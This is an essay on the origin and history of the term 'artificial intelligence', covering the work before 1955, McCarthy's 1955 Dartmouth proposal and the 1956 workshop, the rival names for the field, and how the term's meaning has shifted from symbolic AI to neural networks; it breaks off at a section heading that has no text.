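# The history of the term "artificial intelligence" and what the field's age says about its future

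## Research on thinking machines before 1955

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines perform tasks that require intelligence when people perform them. Its name comes from a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956, so in 2026 people usually say the field is 70 years old. Some infer that because 70 years is not long for a science, AI must be near its beginning, with most of its progress still ahead. This inference, the argument from youth, depends on when the field began, which can be dated in more than one way.

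The idea of a thinking machine is much older than the name. According to *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, people had been discussing the concept for about a decade by 1955, and similar ideas go back hundreds of years. The organised field, meaning the people, institutions and research that have gone under the name, is younger than both, since its first laboratories opened only after the workshop. Anyone who says "70 years" is counting from the name and the workshop, which leaves out work from the 1940s and early 1950s by researchers who already thought they were studying, or even building, machines that think.

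### Neurons as switches

Much of that work starts from a paper about the brain, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). The paper begins from the observation that a nerve cell, or neuron, either fires or stays silent. In its simplified model, a neuron fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at nearly the same moment, unless any inhibitory connection is also active. The only delay that matters is at the junction between two cells, and the wiring never changes.

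Under these rules a few neurons can do logic. If a neuron needs two impulses to fire and has one connection from each of two cells, A and B, it fires only when both have just fired, so its firing means "A and B". If it needs only one impulse, its firing means "A or B". If it needs only one impulse and B's connection is inhibitory, its firing means "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that a formula of this kind describes the behaviour of every net without loops, and that for any formula meeting certain conditions one can construct a net that behaves accordingly.

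"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943), by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, uses a sensory illusion as its worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts designed a small net of idealised neurons that reproduces the effect. Its "heat" neuron fires if the warmth receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent a step after that. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A brief cold touch therefore sets off the heat neuron, and a longer one sets off the cold neuron. They also showed that a net that can read and write on an external tape can compute exactly the same numbers as the idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing had defined a few years earlier.

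McCulloch and Pitts proved in 1943 that a net of neurons that changes with use can always be replaced by a fixed net with loops that gives the same results. They wrote that neither of them took this formal equivalence "to be a factual explanation", and they believed that real learning is a lasting physical change in the nervous system. Their model is an ancestor of the modern neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections, but it assumes that the connections are fixed.

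Computer engineering quickly adopted this vocabulary. The mathematician John von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", written in early 1945, was the first description of the basic design of modern computers, which fetch their instructions, coded as numbers, from a fast store. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh points out how biological the report's language was. Von Neumann took the word "neurons" from McCulloch and Pitts for the elementary logic circuits. He called the larger parts of the machine "organs" and its internal store its "memory". "Memory" no longer sounds like a metaphor, but Haigh notes that at the time it was as jarring as the other terms.

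Despite his vocabulary, von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. In 1955, while dying of cancer, he spent his last working energy on lectures comparing the two. By then he had concluded that neurons combine on-off signals with continuously varying quantities, so they are not truly equivalent to switches. He was one of the people best placed to judge, and he had given up the strict equation of brain and computer at about the time the term "artificial intelligence" appeared.

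### Cybernetics

While writing the 1945 report, von Neumann was also in talks with a group that hoped to found a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that living things and machines are fundamentally the same sort of thing. The society never formed, and its supporters relaunched the effort as cybernetics, a word that the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener took from the Greek for "steersman".

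*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) is subtitled "control and communication in the animal and the machine", and its introduction defines the word as covering all theory of control and communication, in machines and animals alike (quoted in MIT Libraries, *Year 88*, 2011). The central question was how a system steers itself toward a goal. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. McCulloch and Pitts had already claimed that a nervous system that works to reduce such a difference shows purposive behaviour, and that purpose therefore does not require an immaterial mind.

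Brains and computers were a main topic at the cybernetics conferences that the Macy Foundation funded between 1946 and 1953, as was the question of whether machines could learn from their surroundings. British members of the movement were especially ready to describe simple laboratory-built learning devices as brains. Cybernetics included research on neural networks well before anyone called it AI. It was also a wider subject than AI would become, since it covered animals and any self-regulating machine, computer or not. If the study of thinking machines is dated from the start of organised discussion, 1948 and the Macy conferences are about as reasonable a starting point as 1956.

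### Berkeley's giant brains

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and the most active member of the young Association for Computing Machinery, made the boldest claim of the period. His *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computers, held that thinking machines already existed. Two were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and two were at the US Army's research laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland, all finished between 1942 and 1946.

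Because nobody could yet watch a living brain and see how it adds 2 and 3, Berkeley proposed to define thinking by the behaviour people call thinking. He then compared examples of human thinking with what machines could do. A person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking, and an ordinary adding machine can add. A traveller who reads a signpost and picks a road is thinking, and a computer from Bell Laboratories could check whether a number was bigger than 3 and choose a procedure accordingly. Someone who looks up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo is thinking, and the same computer could search a stored list of city blocks for the address. He concluded, "A machine, therefore, can think."

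Under the first case, a desk adding machine would count as thinking, which was broader than Berkeley wanted, so he reserved the term "mechanical brain" for something narrower. A mechanical brain handles information, moves it automatically from one of its parts to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. This definition was still very broad. It included Simon, a device with two light bulbs, some electrical switches and two home-made paper tape readers, which people could build at home by following his instructions. It even included the differential analyzer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked by measuring continuous quantities rather than by handling digits.

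In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the history of the name, Haigh explains Berkeley's view by the equation of neurons with switches. If the two do the same thing, then every digital computer already thinks, and a brain differs from it only in complexity. That idea was certainly current at the time, and Berkeley described the all-or-none firing of nerves at some length. But his opening chapter argues from behaviour, so von Neumann's later discovery that neurons are not switches would not refute it. His argument does depend on the reader accepting that addition is a kind of thinking.

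Berkeley believed that none of the machines could think intuitively, make bright guesses, work out all of its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complicated situation in the outside world, all of which he observed a fox can do. He expected machines to do most or all of this in time, partly because they were so new: "All those finished are children; they have all been born since 1940."

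Berkeley argued in print that the field was young six years before it had its name, though he dated its beginning differently. He correctly predicted from its youth that much more remarkable machines would come soon. He also thought that within a few years machines would probably be able to locate a given piece of information in libraries very quickly, but that took decades.

### Turing's question

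Alan Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges only written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He chose written messages to separate intellect from the body, so that a machine would not be marked down for its looks. His earlier paper *Intelligent Machinery* contains a restricted version of the test.

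Unlike Berkeley, who pointed to existing machines, Turing asked whether one could imagine a digital computer that would do well in the game. He specified that he was not asking whether all digital computers would do well, or whether any present ones would. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing, remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy. He recalled that Turing wrote it quickly to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines, and read it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

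Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast, but he thought the hard part would be writing the program. He guessed that a store of about a billion binary digits would be enough and that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, which would come to roughly a billion digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His guess that speed was not the obstacle now looks wrong. Haigh lists the need for the fastest available computers among the few things that the AI of the twentieth century and the AI of today have in common.

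To avoid needing those sixty programmers, Turing proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter it and try again. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because the experimenter could find the cause of a weakness and fix it. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. Turing had tried this with one simple machine and taught it a few things, but his methods were so unorthodox that he did not count the experiment as a real success. He also foresaw that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Teaching a machine in this way is the idea behind machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task from examples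 or feedback instead of having a person write out every rule. Neural networks are one kind of machine learning, and according to Haigh, they are now almost all that people mean by AI.

In the same pages, Turing also considered giving the child machine a complete system of logic from the start. Its memory would hold statements such as "Everything that teacher says is true", and the machine would derive from them what to do next, including its homework. This is close to what became symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. The two approaches competed for decades, but Turing did not choose between them. He was also undecided about whether to begin with an abstract activity like chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and thought people should try both.

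Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date for this. The nearest modern term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

### What the new field would not count as thinking

Berkeley held that every digital computer already thinks. The people who took up the name "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s sided with Turing against him, and kept the word "thinking" for particular activities that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts or using language. Haigh, in his column in Communications of the ACM, describes this as a retreat from Berkeley's more radical position.

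The case of Herbert Simon, one of those founders, shows how close the two positions were. He first learned about computers from Berkeley's book, and he assembled a mail-order logic kit advertised as a "genuine brain machine". Yet early in 1956 he told his students that he and his colleague Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, by which he meant a program that proved theorems in logic. He considered a computer to be thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it worked out a payroll.

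Berkeley and Simon had little to disagree about on the facts. Berkeley's list of what his giant brains could not do, which included making bright guesses and perceiving the outside world, would have served well as a research plan for the new field. They differed over what a machine must do to count as thinking, and the argument from the field's youth depends on the answer. If Berkeley was right, people had built thinking machines by 1946 and everything since has been improvement, but if Simon was right, the first one was a few weeks old when he announced it to his class.

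## The coining of the term at Dartmouth, 1955–1956

A few months before Simon told his class about his thinking machine, four other researchers requested funding to spend a summer on the same problem. Their proposal, dated 31 August 1955, called the summer a "Research Project on Artificial Intelligence". This is the first known use of the phrase for a programme of research, and it is what people mean by the coining of the term. The two words had appeared together in print long before, mostly in senses unrelated to machines.

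### The proposal

The Dartmouth summer project was John McCarthy's idea. He had joined the college in February 1955 as an assistant professor of mathematics. He had been thinking about intelligent machines since the late 1940s but learned to program a computer only in 1955. His three co-authors had more relevant experience. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped to design the company's 701 computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955, reprinted 2006) called for a "2 month, 10 man study" in the summer of 1956, at an estimated cost of $13,500.

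The proposers started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If someone can state exactly how a person does something, a programmer can write down the steps, so the conjecture suits symbolic AI well. It suits neural networks less well, because a network can learn to do something that nobody has managed to describe. In a Language Log post, Mark Liberman calls the conjecture characteristic of "AI as applied logic", though he also finds the seeds of the statistical and neural approaches in the proposal.

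The proposers listed seven topics:

1. **Automatic computers.** Existing machines might be too slow and small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the proposers thought the major obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of them.
2. **Programming a computer to use a language.** They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture.
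3. **Neuron nets.** They wanted to know how to arrange idealised neurons so that the net forms concepts. Several groups had partial results, and the proposers thought the problem needed more theory.
4. **The size of a calculation.** If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can solve a problem by trying every possible answer. This is inefficient, and to rule it out one needs a way to measure how efficient a calculation is.
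5. **Self-improvement.** They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that people could study this in the abstract.
6. **Abstractions.** They hoped to classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. **Randomness and creativity.** They guessed that creative thinking differs from competent, unimaginative thinking by a dose of randomness, which intuition has to guide.

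The first topic repeats Turing's 1950 guess that programs limited progress more than machines did. The second topic was rules for handling words and the third was networks of neurons, so the name covered both of the approaches that later competed under it. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes a definition of the term from the proposal, which says the problem is to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Her husband Ray, a participant, had a copy of the proposal without that sentence.

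### The grant

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, the month he arrived at Dartmouth. Warren Weaver, who directed its natural sciences division, referred him to Robert Morison, the head of biological and medical research, and told Morison privately that he doubted the foundation should do anything. According to the historian Jonnie Penn's *Animo nullius* (2023), which cites Weaver's and Morison's papers from the foundation's archive, Morison thought mathematical theories of brain function were still "pre-Newtonian". He wanted the organisers to include psychologists, who might keep the group from speculating too wildly about how the brain works, but no psychologists took part. He nevertheless approved $7,500 on 30 November as a "modest gamble".

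The foundation gave about 56 per cent of what the organisers requested, though writers usually say it gave half. McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000, exactly twice the $7,500 grant, and Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives the request as $14,000.

McCarthy also gave different accounts of whether the size of the grant mattered. He once blamed the workshop's troubles partly on a grant that was far too small. But in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a Stanford computer file preserved by SAILDART, he doubted that the organisers had spent all of it and blamed its timing instead. The money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. Timing is the more convincing explanation, since IBM, Bell Laboratories and other employers paid the salaries of their own staff who attended.

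### The summer of 1956

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven people. Six of them, including McCarthy, were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks, and Newell and Simon for two weeks. Two of the six, Donald MacKay and John Holland, never came, and Newell and Simon stayed only a few days. Rochester was busy with a new IBM computer, so he sent his student Trenchard More in his place for three weeks.

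Most of what historians know about daily life at the workshop comes from the notes that More and Ray Solomonoff took. According to both men's notes, it lasted about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August, rather than the six often reported. Ray listed twenty attendees, one only as "Shoulder's friend". Daily sessions drew between three and about eight people. Grace Solomonoff concludes that only McCarthy, Minsky and her husband, Ray, stayed throughout. That slightly overstates Minsky's attendance, since he is not among the four people More recorded for the week of 16 July.

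They met on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one person would usually lead a discussion of his own work. They shared so little vocabulary that one afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary. On 7 August McCarthy asked whether the group wanted to work together on chess. Minsky strongly opposed this and wanted to work on geometry. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who was programming a computer to learn checkers, thought checkers would do as well. Shannon was interested in chess but doubted its relevance to "the art. int. problem", as Ray abbreviated it. They never settled on a joint project.

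### What came of it

McCarthy recalled that Samuel and the team of Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw were the only people at Dartmouth with results from running programs, while he and Minsky "had theories". Newell, Simon and Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, the program behind Simon's announcement to his class. They had designed it to prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. They had started it well before the summer, so it did not originate at the workshop.

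The Dartmouth workshop also contributed to a geometry theorem prover and the programming language Lisp. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should use a diagram and try to prove only what was true in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working prover by 1959. McCarthy learned about list processing from Newell and Simon. A list can grow as a program runs, and it can represent the structure of a formula, so that a sum becomes a plus sign followed by the things to add. McCarthy used list processing in Lisp, which he started in the autumn of 1958.

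The third is an exchange between McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff, who wanted to know how a machine could predict the next item in a long sequence of symbols describing events in the world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that had printed exactly his sequence and was about to print the next symbol. McCarthy suggested that he would bet on the computer being right. Solomonoff found this reasonable, and it helped him toward his later theory of prediction, which considers the programs that could have produced a sequence and gives the most weight to the shortest.

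The workshop had few other visible results. The participants wrote no joint report. McCarthy had hoped to present his summary of the summer and Ray Solomonoff's paper at a September symposium, but he missed a deadline and neither appeared in the proceedings. In his private notes, Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He listed getting an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is" among its main benefits.

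McCarthy agreed that the workshop's scientific results were meagre. People already working on AI mostly carried on as before, and people working on other things did not switch. He dated the first continuous work in the field to Newell and Simon in 1954, two years before the workshop, which others call its beginning. He credited Dartmouth with naming the subject. As evidence he cited a 1958 conversation in which he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that they wanted to start an AI laboratory. Wiesner was enthusiastic, and McCarthy implied that two years earlier they would have got "a blank stare".

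McCarthy told the same story in more detail in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He asked Wiesner for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch, and Wiesner asked whether he would also like six graduate students. Wiesner had promised to support six mathematics students with money from a large military contract and did not know what to do with them. The name may have helped, but Wiesner already had a reason to agree. Penn, following the historian Ronald Kline, thinks the workshop did not establish AI, and attributes the field's growth to the companies, universities and military funders that backed its early leaders. Within a decade of the workshop, the AI group at MIT reportedly had an annual budget in the millions.

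### 1955 or 1956

Sources give different years for the coining because some date it by the proposal and others by the event. The Dartmouth (2023), the college's student newspaper, reported that scientists coined the term at the 1956 meeting. Its earlier article *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006) credits McCarthy with coining it in the title of the 1956 conference, but he and his colleagues had written that title in August 1955. Hertog also dates the proposal to 1956, but she quotes McCarthy hoping to have a model of his machine ready "by summer 1956", which suggests he wrote it earlier. *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), from the college's Rauner Special Collections Library, correctly states that McCarthy coined the term in the proposal. The Oxford English Dictionary also takes its first quotation for the term from the proposal.

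Dating the term to 1956 is an easy mistake to make. Probably few people saw the phrase in 1955, because the proposal was a typescript addressed to a single funder, and the workshop was the first event to carry the name. 1956 is a sensible date for the start of the field, and Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* uses it that way. The college is planning its celebrations of the workshop's seventieth anniversary for the autumn of 2026, about a year after the term turned seventy in August 2025.

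### Why McCarthy chose it

Four people signed the proposal, but the stronger case is that McCarthy alone coined the phrase. He said in 1987 that he chose the name himself, "after some thought", and he could explain why he wanted it. Some sources, including Hertog and *Coining the Term, Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online history of information, credit all four.

The explanation goes back to 1952, when McCarthy and Minsky spent the summer in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. McCarthy and Shannon decided to collect papers on the subject for a book. McCarthy wanted the word "intelligence" in the title, but Shannon refused because he did not want the book to sound arrogant. It came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers they received were about automata, which are abstract models of machines, and only one or two were about what McCarthy had hoped for. He admitted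 in 2007 that he had no right to complain, since one of the papers was a famous one by the logician Stephen Kleene. But he was disappointed, and when it came to naming the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The disagreement over the title also makes Shannon the least likely of the four to have come up with the phrase.

In a review of a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, McCarthy wrote that another of his reasons for inventing the term was to escape association with cybernetics, the field Wiener had named. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, meaning control by continuously varying signals, was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. Systems Community of Inquiry's *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* reproduces the passage.

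McCarthy avoided the word "cybernetics", but some of the people who came to Dartmouth worked in that field. Warren McCulloch, whose idealised neurons had been part of cybernetics from the beginning, argued there that the brain is a Turing machine. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby talked about his new book, *Introduction to Cybernetics*, and his homeostat, a device that kept changing its own wiring until it reached a stable state. Ray Solomonoff had told a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics, by which he meant thinking machines, had been his chief interest for four or five years. Dating the field from 1956 therefore means dating it from McCarthy's deliberate separation of his subject from cybernetics, when several of his guests were still working in both.

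Nearly all of this is McCarthy's testimony from decades later. He warned in 1987 that he was relying on memory without having looked at any documents, and that the job needed a historian. His memory misled him about a 1948 symposium on the brain, which gave him the idea of making computers intelligent. He had long supposed that the participants discussed that idea, but when he eventually checked the proceedings he found no hint of it. But Kline's history of cybernetics also describes the *Automata Studies* quarrel, so McCarthy is not the only source for it. None of these accounts records a rival claim from Minsky, Rochester or Shannon.

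### Earlier uses of the phrase

McCarthy did not claim to be the first to put the two words together. In 1987 he vaguely recalled seeing or hearing the name before. Twenty years later he still had "a vague feeling that I'd heard the phrase before", and he had never been able to track it down.

The phrase had earlier uses that had nothing to do with machines. Liberman found it in a 1792 English translation of Proclus's commentary on Euclid, where a simple problem "requires no artificial intelligence". "Artificial" is used there in an old sense of skilful or expert, so the translator meant that the problem needs no expert understanding. In an 1869 article on Gladstone's financial policy, the phrase still seems to be a compliment. By 1889, when it appears in an English version of the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, "artificial" means something like tricky or unnatural. An 1891 book on architecture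 uses it in much the same way, and in *The Degeneracy of Aristocracy* (1907) William Allen Sturdy used the phrase at least eight times for a kind of unnatural cunning.

Edmond Hamilton used the term in his story "Moon of the Unforgotten", published in the magazine *Startling Stories* in January 1951, where a metal giant called Grag has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". In *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Shapiro (2022) offered the line as an earlier example than the Oxford dictionary's 1955 quotation.

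Whether Hamilton's sentence counts depends on the sense of the term. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* defines "an artificial intelligence" as a computer or program that can reason like a human being. It puts Hamilton's sentence in square brackets, as an example of a related sense, because Grag has artificial intelligence but is not himself "an artificial intelligence". Its first full example is from Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah*, in 1969. If that is the earliest use in science fiction, people had been calling the field artificial intelligence for more than a decade before anyone in the genre called a machine "an artificial intelligence".

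McCarthy may have half-remembered Grag, since the date fits, but nothing in his accounts connects him with the story. He may simply have heard someone use the phrase. Liberman points out that the proposers used it repeatedly without quotation marks or capitals, which suggests either that it was already current in conversation or that they thought its meaning was obvious. Researchers at the time did mark words they felt uneasy about. For example, Minsky put quotation marks around "learning" in his 1954 thesis when he applied the word to machines.

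"The origin of the term" could mean any of three events. The words appeared together by 1792 at the latest, and perhaps earlier. They first named a research programme in August 1955. General adoption took several more years, during which competing terms were also in use.

### The rival names

At the workshop itself, "artificial intelligence" was only one of several names in use. Ray Solomonoff's notes mix "art. int." with "T.M.", for thinking machine. Minsky adopted McCarthy's phrase quickly and had written a paper called "A Framework for Artificial Intelligence" by 4 July 1956. The computing profession had no settled name either. In 1958 people wrote to the new journal *Communications of the ACM* to suggest "synnoetics", "comptology" and "computer science".

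Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing". According to Penn, they resisted McCarthy's term partly over credit, because their results, obtained at the RAND Corporation, had lent weight to the abstract theories of McCarthy and Minsky. They also presented their work as an advance in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should make decisions. "Complex information processing" describes what a program like the Logic Theorist does, whereas "artificial intelligence" describes what its makers hope to achieve. McCarthy believed his name won because people came to see the importance of stating the long-term goal. By the late 1950s, Newell and Simon were using both names, along with "heuristic programming", interchangeably. Penn sees no clear reason for this change except that McCarthy's term had caught on at MIT and elsewhere.

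McCarthy added that the organisations that resisted the name longest did not contribute much to the subject. That would be unfair to Carnegie, where Newell and Simon worked. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), he remembered its AI research as "complex information processing", but Carnegie became one of the three leading American centres.

"Mechanization of thought processes" was the title of a 1958 symposium at Teddington in England. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, credits the symposium with stimulating British research in the area and treats the phrase as a competing brand to "artificial intelligence" for much the same work. Researchers did not divide neatly between the two brands. McCarthy, for example, gave one of his best-known early papers, "Programs with Common Sense", at Teddington.

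"Machine intelligence" is harder to attribute to anyone. It is close to the title of Turing's *Intelligent Machinery*, and McCarthy used it in 1987 to describe what he and Minsky had been working on at Bell Laboratories in 1952, though he said in 2007 that he had no phrase for it at the time. It was also the sort of phrase that Shannon refused to put on the cover of *Automata Studies*. It would have stated the field's aim just as clearly, and McCarthy did not explain why he preferred "artificial". The choice is a little odd given his views, since "artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, as well as man-made. When his interviewer in 2007 spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He wanted to make computers *be* intelligent, and he thought intelligence was the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a machine did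 them.

The name was reaching the public by 1958. The dictionary-style entry *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025) quotes a Michigan newspaper from April of that year, which told readers that their grandchildren would have "artificial intelligence machines" to write letters, cook meals and drive cars. In September McCarthy and Minsky founded the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project, and by 1963 its memos were using the abbreviation "A.I." IBM, by contrast, shut down its AI research in 1959, including Gelernter's group. McCarthy had heard that this was partly for public relations, because IBM thought talk of machines as smart as people was bad for its image. By his account, the company did no AI work officially until 1983.

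## What the name has been applied to since 1956

The field has a single age only if "artificial intelligence" has referred to the same field since 1956. Researchers applied the name to neural networks in 1955. From about 1970 to 2010, they used it mainly for programs that followed explicit rules and rarely for neural networks. They now use it for little besides neural networks.

### Symbols in, networks out

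At first the name covered both approaches. The best-known early neural network was the Mark I Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military funding. A crude 400-pixel camera fed signals through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. During training, the machine strengthened some weights and weakened others to make its outputs fit the sample images better. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) says that Rosenblatt was initially as prominent as McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, now remembered as the founders of AI.

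All four men came to favour symbolic AI. Minsky, who had started with nerve nets, published a book with Seymour Papert in 1969 showing that a perceptron with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Newell later described the split as one between university departments, with the network researchers ending up in electrical engineering and the AI researchers in computer science. A citation analysis that Haigh mentions in Communications of the ACM fits this account. Neural network research was prominent through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but in the 1970s and 1980s researchers cited it much less often than symbolic work.

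Textbooks made the narrower meaning standard. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), in Communications of the ACM, identified seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely adopted, by Patrick Winston of MIT, did not mention neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects that neural networks now dominate. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, arguing that no program that started from a random network had successfully learned anything.

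Neural network research continued under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning", much of it in engineering schools. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh cites, argues that pattern recognition had always had a largely separate research community and was never just a branch of AI. The main technical problem in neural network research was how to train a network with several layers, where each input affects each output by many paths. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential solution, back-propagation. The method works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department. Hinton had trained partly in AI, but he soon left Carnegie Mellon, one of AI's main centres, for Toronto.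 The method behind today's AI systems therefore developed largely outside the field then called AI.

### Expert systems

In the 1980s the name mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led their development at Stanford. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote rules from what they said, and ran the program on test cases. When it made a mistake, the engineer traced the error back through the rules and asked the specialist what to change. One of Feigenbaum's systems, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. His group separated its reasoning part from the medical rules so that other people could use it with rules from another subject.

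Companies adopted the idea. The computer manufacturer DEC used a system called XCON to turn customers' orders into specifications for building the computers. XCON's first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Even during this boom, promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence", and by the late 1980s writers used the two phrases about equally often. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned an AI conference that inflated expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, funding would vanish and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Most of this had happened by the end of the decade. Companies found that they needed specialists to maintain the software that was meant to replace experts. DEC had 59 technical staff looking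 after its systems in 1989.

### Work under other names

Many people then renamed their work. In the 1990s developers sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and similar rules became central to network security. Neural network researchers kept to "machine learning" and later "deep learning", partly because the collapse had given "artificial intelligence" a bad reputation and partly because supporters of symbolic AI dominated the AI societies. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

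IBM's work on language, as Haigh describes it in *Communications of the ACM*, shows most clearly how loosely the name was applied. From the 1970s a group under Fred Jelinek estimated how likely each English word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. To get enough text, the group used 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. The US defence agency ARPA classed its own speech recognition programme of the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way, which helps to explain McCarthy's recollection that IBM did no official AI work before 1983. IBM did promote its Watson system as AI when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, although Watson also used statistical methods, finding passages statistically similar to the clues.

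The researchers who kept the name also changed their methods. Earlier AI programs had mostly treated statements as true or false. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published what became the standard textbook, and organised it around the "agent", meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. They counted a thermostat as a very simple agent. Cyberneticians had used the same example, and McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep his distance from cybernetics.

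### The name comes back

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition competition, where it greatly outperformed programs that specialists had refined for years. The investment that followed was at first in "machine learning", but within a few years the people building neural networks were calling their work AI. Wooldridge wrote in a 2021 book that many machine learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to have their work called AI. Haigh thinks Wooldridge's remark was already out of date when the book appeared (*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Communications of the ACM, 2025).

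Haigh attributes the name's return to popular culture. Most people have come across artificial intelligence many times in films and novels, while "large language model", the term for a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, sounds technical and unfamiliar. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how companies chose their words. The old name may also have returned partly because it fits the new technology better. A program that holds a conversation is much closer to what Turing and McCarthy had in mind than one that reads the digits on a cheque.

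The public now mostly uses the term for systems that converse. Wooldridge had written that the internet's simple chatbots, which picked replies by keyword, "are not AI". By 2025, Haigh found that anyone at his university who mentioned artificial intelligence almost certainly meant generative AI, systems that produce text or images. Companies also sell "AI agents", which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as writing and running code. This is a much narrower sense of "agent" than the one that included thermostats.

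Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has pointed out how odd it is that Wiener's research programme now dominates under the name McCarthy chose. Wiener's programme was closely tied to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, while McCarthy's was tied to logic. Jordan expected even this dominance to be temporary, because fashions swing back and forth more in AI than in most fields.

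### Haigh's brand thesis

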